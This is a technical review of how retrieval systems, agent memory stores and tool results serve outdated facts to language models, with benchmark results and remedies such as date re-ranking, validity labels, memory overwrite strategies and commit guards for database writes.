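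This happened even though the prompt gave the current date, showed when each document was last modified, and told the model to prioritise the most current information. The models were also poor at judging which passage was current. Llama-3.1-70B got 36% of answers wrong when it recognised only the outdated passage and 23% wrong when it recognised only the current one, so recognising the current passage seems to help more.

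Models gave more wrong answers when the search found only the outdated passage than when it found neither the outdated passage nor the current one, because they admitted uncertainty more often when they had no evidence. Ouyang and colleagues caution that their outdated passages come from earlier versions of the same articles. The two versions are therefore very similar, whereas outdated pages on the open web vary much more.

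### Newer models that search the web

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. It used 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models. With search, the models correctly answered 86–95% of open questions, such as which club a footballer plays for.

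Many of the remaining errors came from reading too little. In one case, dated 8 August 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched once, opened no page, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

Models gave stale answers 6.4% of the time when they relied only on snippets, the short extracts in search results, and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it. These rates combine seven model configurations, and the least accurate, qwen3-8b, also skipped opening pages most often, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models.

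A further test put the relevant page in the prompt. Of 50 outdated claims about sport, gemma-4-31b accepted none, down from 14 when it had to find the page itself. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The weaker qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

These low error rates don't show that newer models resist outdated documents, because Walters and colleagues always made a current page available, and the outdated value often came from the question or the model's training rather than from a document. Ahmed and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the model knew the current answer and the only document was outdated. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so a stronger one might do better.

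### Facts that only the company knows

All these tests use public facts, which a model may have learned in training. An agent at a shop mostly needs private facts. No model learns the shop's refund window in training, so the agent has no correct answer to compare with an outdated policy. The poisoning rate can't measure this case, because the model has no correct answers without a document.

Models probably follow an outdated private document about as often as a current one, since the two look alike to a model that knows neither answer. The results in *StaleBench* are consistent with this. The two models tested answered 9% and 24% of questions correctly with no context, but 0% when the context held only a stale version of the fact.

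In the threshold calculation above, a model with no knowledge of its own has $a_0 = 0$, so retrieval can only increase the number of correct answers, and leaving it out isn't a solution here. But an outdated document makes the agent more likely to pay the wrong refund, whereas with no document it might say that it doesn't know and pass the customer to a person.

Even strong models can struggle when company records hold several versions. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with such records, describes a revised memo that corrected an interview count from 43 to 34. The memo also added a new row with the value 23, while another system still showed 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, answered 34. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

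### Missing information and the 66.1% figure

Google Research's post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, one of Google's open models, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Practitioners' articles sometimes cite these figures to warn about stale documents. For example, tianpan.co's *Stale Docs, Confident Answers* says Google found that "insufficient or outdated context" raises the hallucination rate by this amount, but the post doesn't mention outdated context in this finding.

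*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and explicitly allows that answer to be incorrect. A clear but outdated page would therefore usually count as sufficient, such as one that says "returns within 30 days" after the policy has changed. Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, so two conflicting versions of a policy might count as insufficient.

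The two percentages may also describe different sets of questions. The study's charts show results without retrieval for all questions, but split those with retrieval by whether the context was sufficient. If the Gemma figures follow that layout, part of the rise could come from the questions with insufficient context being harder. On a separate set of 115 human-labelled questions, Gemma wrongly answered 34.6% of those with insufficient context, and GPT-4o 15.4%.

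Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when they had any retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. An outdated page could also make models less likely to decline, although the study didn't test that case separately.

Another test, *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), uses time-sensitive finance, economics and policy documents, which it alters by rewording the text or removing the answer. It never replaces this year's figure with last year's, so its results show how models cope with changed wording and missing answers but provide little evidence of how they handle facts that have changed.

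### Ranking documents by date

Operators can try to keep outdated documents away from the model by re-ranking, which reorders search results before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that combines a document's similarity to the question with its age and any wording about supersession:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + \frac{\text{notice}}{10}$$

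Similarity is the cosine measure, recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest, and notice is 1 if the text explicitly mentions supersession and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop's old policy has a similarity of 0.82 to a customer's question, and the new one 0.80. The old policy would rank higher on similarity alone. If the dates are correct and neither text mentions supersession, the old policy scores 0.41 and the new one 0.90. If a file migration swapped their dates, the old policy would rank first, with 0.91 to the new one's 0.40.

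In the experiment, each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but the rates were still between 53% and 61%. Without dates, its effect ranged from a four-point improvement to a slight worsening. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker did worse than ordinary similarity search, never selecting the current document in any subject.

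Favouring recent documents can also push the right one out of the top results. When Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for age to their search engine, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with a current, relevant document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

The settings also matter. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* uses a bonus of up to 0.3 that halves every 14 days. After 60 days, a new policy's bonus has shrunk to about 0.015, so a small difference in wording could make the old policy rank above it again. The newest document must also be among the candidates, and software that re-ranks only the few most similar passages may have already discarded it.

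### Dates and instructions in the prompt

Showing dates can help when the model has several versions to compare. In *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), adding dates to the evidence raised accuracy from 28.4% to 40.3% on 211 questions about long conversations. Keeping only recent evidence worked best for questions about updated facts, but it discarded earlier material needed to answer other questions. Dates may have helped so little in the two-date test because the model had only one document.

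Models can also base an answer on the wrong date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) paired a question with two conflicting revisions of a text and changed only their stated collection dates. This could change the answer, even though a collection date doesn't show when a statement applied. An index that displays its own refresh date beside a passage could mislead a model in the same way.

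Rewording the instructions is easier but involves a trade-off. Removing an order to follow the document lowered poisoning by 36 to 38 percentage points in the medical test. For private facts, however, the agent has to rely on the document, and an agent allowed to overrule the shop's policy would cause different errors. Letting the agent decline may be safer. In a check by Walters and colleagues, requiring a fixed answer line, which usually allowed "cannot verify", lowered Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points. Repeating the full question after each opened page also recovered 41 of 157 failed checks.

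### Explicit validity labels

A validity label states when a document's contents begin and stop applying. Of the remedies tested here, it has the strongest result, at least in large models, which made 47 to 50 correct switches out of 50. The software can also use labels to filter documents before the model sees them. *NuggetIndex* (2026) splits documents into short facts with validity intervals and retrieves only those valid at the time of the question. On one set of questions, only 1% of its answers contained inconsistent facts. On another set, keeping only the latest snapshot of a collection gave even fewer conflicts but retrieved none of the facts needed.

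Most documents lack such labels, and software can't reliably extract them. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a retrieval system that stores validity dates, records them only when the text states a period, which it describes as rare in most collections. It treats statements without dates as always valid, so an unlabelled refund policy would never expire. It therefore relies mainly on a document order supplied by the operator, and when two statements contradict each other, it uses the one from the later document. This fails when an older rule still applies to some cases, such as purchases made before the rule changed.

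Labels also depend on someone noticing the change. A label can stop an agent from using an old copy still in the index, but a source that nobody updates won't get an end date either.

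## Agent memories that hold several versions of one fact

A stored memory often has no original to check it against, unlike a document index, which copies text that people maintain and can eventually pick up their corrections. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent in January that she lives in Leeds and in June that she has moved to York. The agent's notes may be the only record of either statement, so the memory software has to work out that the later one replaces the earlier one.

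Most memory software uses a language model to extract short factual statements from each incoming message. The software stores each statement, sometimes after comparing it with similar stored statements and changing or deleting them. When the agent later needs a fact, the software usually searches the statements by embedding, as it would a document index, and gives the model the closest five or ten.

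### Why search can't pick the current version

*StaleBench* gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan. An agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone then asks which team Sagan plays for now, both statements match the question about equally well, because it names Sagan but neither team. The word "now" doesn't help, because neither statement contains a date. If $n$ stored versions of a fact are about equally similar to the question, the current one ranks first with a probability of about $1/n$.

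The benchmark has 892 facts about public figures and organisations, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner. Each changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, and they have 2.1 different values on average. The benchmark uses 424 facts to tune settings and reports results on the other 468, which produce 995 statements. The memory receives these statements in date order and then answers one question about each fact. Plain similarity search returned the current version first for 46.4% of questions and a stale version first for 53%. The 46.4% is close to the $1/2.1 \approx 48\%$ that the formula gives.

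An obvious fix is to take the two most similar statements and rank the newer one first. This raised the share of correct first results to 92.5%. It worked for 96.7% of facts with two versions but only 53.3% of those with three or more, because the current version might not be among the two statements.

### Correct first results and wrong answers

The agent's model reads all the returned statements, not just the first. *StaleBench* gave the first five statements to two open models. Re-ranking changed only the order of these five, but it raised GLM-4.6's answer accuracy from 61.1% to 67.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 55.8% to 32.9%.

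Qwen tended to repeat whichever version it read last. It answered 99.1% of questions correctly when given only the current statement, 85.0% when an old version came before it, and 31.4% when the old version came after it. Re-ranking moves the current version to the top, which puts old versions after it. Reversing the re-ranked list raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%. Order affected GLM-4.6 less, but adding one old version still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

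*StaleBench* calls a set of results contaminated if it contains both a current and a stale version of the fact in question. Its contamination@5 measure is the share of questions for which the first five results are contaminated, and it was 97.4% both with and without re-ranking. A store that has lost the current version scores zero, so the measure means little unless the operator also checks that the current version is present. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses "contamination" differently, for the share of facts accepted by a memory that are incorrect.

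*StaleBench* isolated the effect of contamination by comparing two stores that returned the same first result for all 468 questions. Both identified the person or organisation in the question and listed the matching statements with the newest first. The first result was correct for 98.9% of questions, so a test that checked only that result would have rated the stores as equal. One store had overwritten old versions as new ones arrived, so its other four results were statements about other facts. The other had kept everything, so some of its other four results were old versions of the same fact. Qwen answered 98.3% of questions correctly (460) from the store that overwrote old versions and 32.7% (153) from the one that kept them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%.

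Showing the year beside each statement closed most of the gap. Qwen then scored 98.3% with either store, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2% and 95.7%. Qwen scored 95.9% even with plain similarity search once the years were visible, so an operator with reliable dates may gain more by showing them to the model than by using them to re-rank results.

Information about order doesn't always help this much. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65, and all 50 new errors repeated the obsolete value. But the updates were invented,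 such as a claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the obsolete values were often true. The models may therefore have preferred what they had learned in training, which would matter less for a fact they probably never learned, such as a customer's address.

### Overwriting, marking as invalid and keeping everything

An agent's memory store can overwrite an old fact, keep it but mark it as invalid, or keep every version and let the search or the model choose between them. *StaleBench* found that the first two methods were equally accurate when the software reliably recognised new versions of a fact. Both ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions, with no contamination. Overwriting left 467 statements in the store, while marking kept all 995.

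Whether the software overwrites an old fact or marks it as replaced matters when it makes a mistake. One common method treats two statements as the same fact if their embeddings are similar enough. With this method, 73 of 482 overwrites replaced a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store. Marking lets an operator undo such errors, but until someone does, the wrongly marked fact ranks below its supposed replacement. Marking also put the current version first slightly less often than overwriting did with this method, 82.1% against 85.9%.

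Overwriting also usually assumes that the last statement to arrive is the newest, but a forwarded email or a delayed import can deliver an old statement last. When this happened for a quarter of the facts, the share of first results that were correct fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. For those facts, the store held only the stale version, with nothing to contradict it, so contamination stayed at zero. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later timestamp prevented this error, but that rule scored 48.8% when the timestamps were scrambled.

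### Recognising two statements about the same fact

Overwriting and marking both require the software to find the earlier statement about the same fact. Keeping every version only postpones the problem, because the re-ranker needs all of them among its candidates and the model has to detect that they conflict.

People rarely repeat a full name, so a test with matching full names makes this look too easy. A harder version of the test uses short forms in later statements where possible, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard or "Los Angeles" for the Los Angeles Rams. For stores that overwrite, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the current version came first.

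| How the software recognises the same fact | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| A language model, GLM-4.6, decides | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Approximate match of spelling | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| List of full and short names | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| The same list, also applied to the question | 99.4 | 91.2 |
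| Perfect recognition when storing | 97.9 | 82.7 |

When names were shortened, exact matching split 89% of facts across several records, so new versions no longer replaced old ones. GLM-4.6's errors were mostly failures to merge statements, although the software had usually given it the right candidate. It had no list of names, so its result isn't directly comparable with those of the methods that had one.

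Identifying every person correctly when storing statements wasn't enough, because a search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss a statement that mentions only "Ebrard". Also using the list to identify the person in the question avoids many of these misses. These results are probably optimistic, since the list contained every short form in the test and the questions always used full names. Software that compares spellings can't connect the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi with his nickname VR46, and the benchmark doesn't test pronouns.

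### How four memory systems failed

*StaleBench* also tested three available systems, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, and its own reconstruction of ERASE, a published method with no fixed release. The table shows the percentage of 150 questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly using each system's results without dates. Qwen also managed the memories, except where the table names GLM-4.6.

| System | Full names | Shortened names |
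|---|---|---|
| Similarity search alone | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Mem0, older release | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Mem0, newer release | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Graphiti, default search | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 89.3 | 77.3 |
| LangMem | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 61.3 | 41.3 |
| ERASE | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 98.0 | 81.3 |

Mem0's older release uses a model to decide whether to add, update or delete a memory. When that model was Qwen, some updates changed a memory's label but left the old text in place, and 84 of 150 searches returned at least one such memory. The newer release made no updates or deletions and turned 329 statements into 857 memories.

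Mem0's new method only adds facts and relies on search to rank current ones higher, according to its migration guide, *Platform*. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that Mem0 made this change because overwriting facts destroyed useful context. For example, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, an agent needs both facts to understand "your old neighborhood". Mem0 reports that its score on questions about updated knowledge rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on one benchmark. On two versions of a harder benchmark, it scored only 35.7 and 32.5 for resolving contradictions. These figures are for Mem0's hosted service, which has features that the open-source software lacks.

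Keeping every version of a fact can work if the software selects the newest one when it reads the store. When *StaleBench* grouped the newer release's results by person or organisation and kept only the newest memory in each group, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 99.3%. The gain would probably be smaller in real use, because the newest version was always correct in this test. Operators can't easily show the model when each fact was valid, because Mem0 uses that information in ranking but doesn't return it.

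Graphiti, an open-source system from the company Zep, had a different fault. It stores facts as links between people, organisations and other things, and marks a link as invalid when a later statement contradicts it. It did this 157 times for 179 changes, but its default search ignored the markings and ranked an invalid fact above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Putting valid facts first raised answer accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3% without changing the stored data. Documentation for Graphiti hosted on Mintlify states that a search without a time filter returns current facts, which contradicts this result. Zep's own documentation lists the validity timestamps as optional search filters.

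LangMem updated old memories, but it also added a new one for almost every statement and stored guesses, such as that the user probably liked cycling. With GLM-4.6, it often combined a person's whole career into one memory. For 72% of questions, the top memory then included both the current value and an old one. About a quarter of the top memories also mentioned years after 2020, which did not appear in any of the test's statements.

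ERASE retrieves the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Qwen deleted some facts that the new statement didn't concern, and for 13% of questions the search found no version of the fact. GLM-4.6 made far fewer of these mistakes and had the best result of the four systems. When names were shortened, however, the outdated fact was often not among the five retrieved, so the model couldn't remove it.

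All these figures come from 150 facts and a single answering model, so they are better evidence of how each system can fail than of which one an operator should buy.

### Changes that nobody states

The facts in these tests change explicitly, with a new team or a new employer. But people often mention something that makes an old memory inapplicable without pointing that out. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then suggests a cycling route has failed to connect the injury to its memory of how the user commutes.

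The benchmark has 400 such situations and tests each in three ways. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, the second wrongly assumes that it does, and the third is an ordinary request that depends on the new situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models tested, scored 55.2% overall. When the new message concerned the same attribute as the old one, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of direct questions but resisted the false assumption in only 30% of cases.

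Memory software often stored new information but left the old version in place. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in the test, retrieved three entries to compare with a new message, and these included the outdated one 60.5% of the time. It flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype that looks for affected memories when a message arrives and marks them as stale. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But marking the right memory doesn't ensure that the model acts on the change. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with the prototype scored only 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change tested, while Gemini scored 71% and 55% without it.

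### Correcting precomputed memory

Some systems save the internal state a model computes when it reads a text, so that the model doesn't have to process it again for every question. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied a direct copy of this state and a smaller version trained to imitate it. An operator can't simply edit one fact in either version, because the numbers stored for each word depend on the words before it. The operator has to rebuild the memory or supply a correction alongside it.

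Shepard measured the resources needed to rebuild a trained memory by starting with one patient record and adding 13 more, one at a time. Training only on each new record took about a fifteenth of the resources needed to train from scratch on everything, but the final memory answered 37.5% of questions correctly, barely more than the 35.0% for a memory that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training material raised accuracy to 51.8% and took about half the resources of training from scratch. Mixing in all of it raised accuracy to 52.5% but took slightly more resources than starting again. The experiment only added information, so it doesn't show whether repeated training would remove an old fact.

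Supplying a correction takes less computation but is less reliable. Shepard tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions it had answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. Given the outdated text and a single correction, the model correctly answered about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. When the correction was one of 512 updates, the share fell to 9%. The results with one correction were nearly the same whether the model read the outdated text afresh or used its saved state, so precomputing wasn't the main cause of the errors.

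The wording of the correction mattered much more. When a correction repeated the question it answered, the model used it 93% of the time. But the model also adopted a false value worded this way 88% of the time, so anyone able to write corrections could control the answers. An operator would also have to predict the questions to write corrections like this. These results come mainly from one small model, although corrections that repeated the question also did better in a limited check on Qwen3-8B.

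### Deleting old facts or keeping a record

Deleting an old fact is the surest way to keep it from reaching the model, but it also removes evidence of why the agent acted. Suppose that in February, while the 30-day window still applies, the shop's agent refunds a purchase made 25 days earlier, and an auditor asks about it in May. If the memory has since been overwritten with "14 days", the correct refund looks like a mistake. *StaleBench* warns against overwriting when the history itself is the record, as in audits and compliance. Old facts can also help with later tasks, and *PACMI* (2026), a design for managing stale memories, argues for preserving them and tracking which other memories depend on them.

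Keeping both versions is also safer when nobody knows which is right. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. A store that kept only the last report gave a confident answer that was right only by chance. A store that recorded the dispute flagged it every time, and answered 97.9% of questions correctly after a later check settled the dispute. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used fixed rules to resolve conflicts and cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% and 45.3% on two benchmarks, compared with always keeping the last report. The rules also left more cases undecided, which may account for part of the improvement.

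An audit record has to show when a fact was true and when the agent learned of it, and Graphiti stores both. But Zep describes rewriting the text of a fact that is no longer valid, so that "Maria works as a junior manager" becomes a sentence saying that she did until her promotion. The agent didn't see the rewritten sentence at the time, so an auditor would also need the original message.

If a customer asks the shop to erase her personal data, the shop has to delete it rather than mark it as invalid. For most other facts, marking preserves the record. It roughly doubled storage in *StaleBench*, but it doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the software reliably recognises new versions and everyday searches leave out the invalid facts.

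## Tool results that expire before the agent acts

The shop's refund agent acted on an expired result when it paid a customer using the previous night's lookup. An agent can make this mistake in two ways. It may not account for the fact that a night has passed, and so never repeat the lookup. Or it may repeat the lookup just before paying, but the refund window changes before the payment goes through. A better sense of time would prevent only the first failure. To catch a last-moment change, the payment itself has to include the check.

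### Deciding whether to look again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test called TicToc from 1,864 conversations. In each one, the user asks something that an earlier tool result could answer, and the agent can either rely on that result or call the tool again. The conversations cover 76 scenarios, ranging from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock market orders, which change within seconds.

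Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question. The pauses average about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information, and about three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions for which these people had a clear preference.

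The score gives equal weight to calling the tool when people wanted a call and answering directly when they didn't:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{C} + \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here, people wanted a new call in $C$ cases, and the model made one in $c$ of them. They wanted a direct answer in $D$ cases, and the model gave one in $d$ of them. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it.

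Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical to a model, and the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often with timestamps, but they did so whether or not people wanted a new call. They also called it more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were of similar length, so they may have been roughly estimating elapsed time from the number of messages.

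A one-line reminder that the environment might have changed had little effect. Longer instructions with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, but did little for most other models. Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used 50 scenarios to train five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, to prefer the choice people had made. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, so they hadn't simply memorised which subjects need a new lookup.

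TicToc measures how closely models match people's judgments about when to check. It doesn't record whether the baggage rules or the orders had changed, so a low score doesn't show how many answers were wrong. The models tested are also more than a year old.

### Knowing the date but ignoring it

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on conversations that resume after a long pause. In their main example, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent's notes include advice to fast beforehand, bring documents and rest early. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The notes haven't changed, but the advice to fast no longer applies, and there is no record of whether the user attended.

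The researchers collected 940 responses from five models, which could call a clock to get the current date. When the user's message gave no date, the four models that show their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 responses. In 342 of 346 responses written after the event, the reasoning stated that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342, the final answer still treated the event as upcoming, for example by telling the user how to prepare for it.

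Nearly all of these contradictions came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58 of 87 responses) and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (53 of 88). The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84 responses, which suggests that the problem isn't inherent in language models.

Su and colleagues also varied how the software supplied the date. The table compares each method with leaving the model to call the clock itself.

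| What the software added | Responses treating a past event as upcoming, before → after | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 71 → 28 | 118 |
| A clock result already in the conversation | 73 → 32 | 124 |
| A note giving both dates and stating that the event had passed | 73 → 0 | 123 |

The note removed this error but may have encouraged another. About half of the responses written with the note used words associated with completing the event, although the records didn't show whether the user had gone. The count came from matching words, so it includes cautious mentions, such as asking whether the check took place. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and another language model graded most aspects of the answers.

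This note succeeded, but when Cheng and colleagues added the elapsed time to each message in TicToc, such as "2 minutes passed", scores rose by no more than four percentage points. The model still had to judge whether two minutes was a long time for that kind of information, whereas in the health-check test the software had already drawn the conclusion. Software can easily do this for a dated appointment, but for a stock level or a spending limit, somebody first has to decide how long the value stays usable.

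Some services set a time limit on the results they return. A cloud storage service, for example, can issue a download link that works for only a few minutes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks involving such links, login tokens and similar items. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. Models could also fail by altering a link or token when copying it, so the score doesn't measure timing alone. Telling a model afterwards which mistake it had made didn't help with timing failures, because feedback such as "you waited too long" doesn't include a next step. Wang and colleagues suggest giving expiry times in a form that software can read, so that the software could fetch a new link before the old one expires.

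An expired link at least causes a visible error. An expired refund limit doesn't, because the number looks the same as before.

### Replacing an old reading in the agent's context

Many tool results have no known expiry date, so the software has to detect when the source changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings file, where the threshold for free shipping is 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent still has the old figure in its context and says the order doesn't qualify.

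The Concord system records which file and lines each reading came from. If an edit changes those lines slightly, Concord corrects the reading directly in the agent's context. If the change is larger, it removes the old reading and prompts the agent to read the file again.

The researchers tested this on 40 question-answering tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each task, the agent read a file containing an altered fact, and the software then restored the original file. The table shows how many answers matched the restored file.

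| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A list of changes it had to read before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A corrected context (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Concord also used 41% to 53% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, than the method that made the agent read a list of changes. An agent that receives a correction doesn't have to decide whether to reread the file, as it would after an alert.

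Models without help might score lower on private information, because the restored facts were true facts about the world that they could have learned in training. Concord's perfect score depended on detecting every change, which it did in this test by monitoring the tool that edited the files. If someone could edit the settings in another program, the operator would need a way to detect those edits too.

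### The gap between checking and acting

Information that is current when an agent reads it can change before the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) apply the term to agents when one tool call reads something and a later call assumes it is still true. They found this pattern in most of the everyday banking, travel and office tasks they examined. They were mainly concerned with attackers, but an ordinary edit by a colleague can cause the same error.

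A shorter gap reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a gap of length $g$ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda g}$$

Suppose the stock level of a kettle changes every ten minutes on average. If the agent checks the stock and then waits an hour for approval, the level will almost certainly change in the meantime. If it checks again two seconds before confirming the order, about three in 1,000 such orders would still rely on an old stock level.

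An AWS outage in October 2025 shows how serious a last-moment error can be, although it didn't involve an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. One program writes plans that list the addresses other computers should use to reach DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

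On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually delayed after making this check. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old plan, and the clean-up deleted that plan because it was so out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the Northern Virginia region. The automatic system couldn't recover, so staff repaired it by hand. DynamoDB had problems for almost three hours, and most of the resulting faults in other AWS services lasted until the following afternoon.

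The Enactors used transactions, which ensure that an update happens completely or not at all, but they checked for a newer plan before the transaction began. If the update itself had required the plan to be newer than the one in place, it would probably have rejected the old plan. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the fault before turning it back on.

### How databases close the gap

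A program can keep a tool result from expiring by locking the record, so that nobody else can change it until the work is finished. This suits programs that finish in milliseconds. But if the refund agent locked the shop's settings while waiting overnight for a photograph, the manager couldn't change the refund window. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, also point out that an agent may rely on several databases and documents, and a transaction in one database can't protect all of them.

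Optimistic concurrency control avoids the long lock. The database gives each record a version number and raises it with every change. The agent reads version 17, takes as long as it needs, then asks the database to make its change only if the record is still at version 17. The database compares the versions and writes the change in one indivisible, or atomic, step. If someone has already changed the record, the database rejects the agent's change. This kind of check, made when an action takes effect, is a commit guard.

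A version check can also stop actions that are still safe. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, an agent prepares an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The agent should stop if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund. But the refund is still valid if the limit falls only to £90 or the customer's display name changes. All four changes produce a new version number, so the agent can't tell from the number alone whether to stop.

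Lyu and colleagues record the conditions that justify an action, such as "the amount doesn't exceed the limit", and recheck them when something changes. In tests, their system let every safe action proceed and stopped every unsafe one, while a simple version check made the agent start again after every harmless change. However, the 210,000 test runs repeated only 15 scripted cases, and the developers had written the correct conditions in advance.

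### Which changes should stop an action

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares commit guards on a real PostgreSQL database, using a test called ShiftGuard. One of the test's 16 operations promotes a snapshot, which means that other programs start using that saved copy of the data. The agent has seen that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that company policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17.

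The researchers then made a change just before the agent's write and tried three checks. A global check blocks the write if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it if the snapshot's own record has changed. A condition check blocks it only if one of the facts that make the promotion safe is no longer true.

| Change before the promotion | Global check | Version check | Condition check |
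|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes, and the version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a log note elsewhere, and the version stays at 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Without a guard, 45.5% of writes in the scripted trials were unsafe. All three guards prevented every unsafe write that their designers had planned for. After a harmless change, the global check blocked 100% of writes, the version check blocked 80%, and the condition check blocked none. These percentages depend on the mix of changes that the researchers chose. A company whose records change mainly for trivial reasons would gain more from a condition check than one whose changes usually matter.

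The trials also tested looking again just before acting. Ordinary software read the record, checked the conditions and then sent a separate write. When the researchers forced a change between the read and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of checked writes were unsafe, compared with 66% of unchecked writes in the busiest of those trials.

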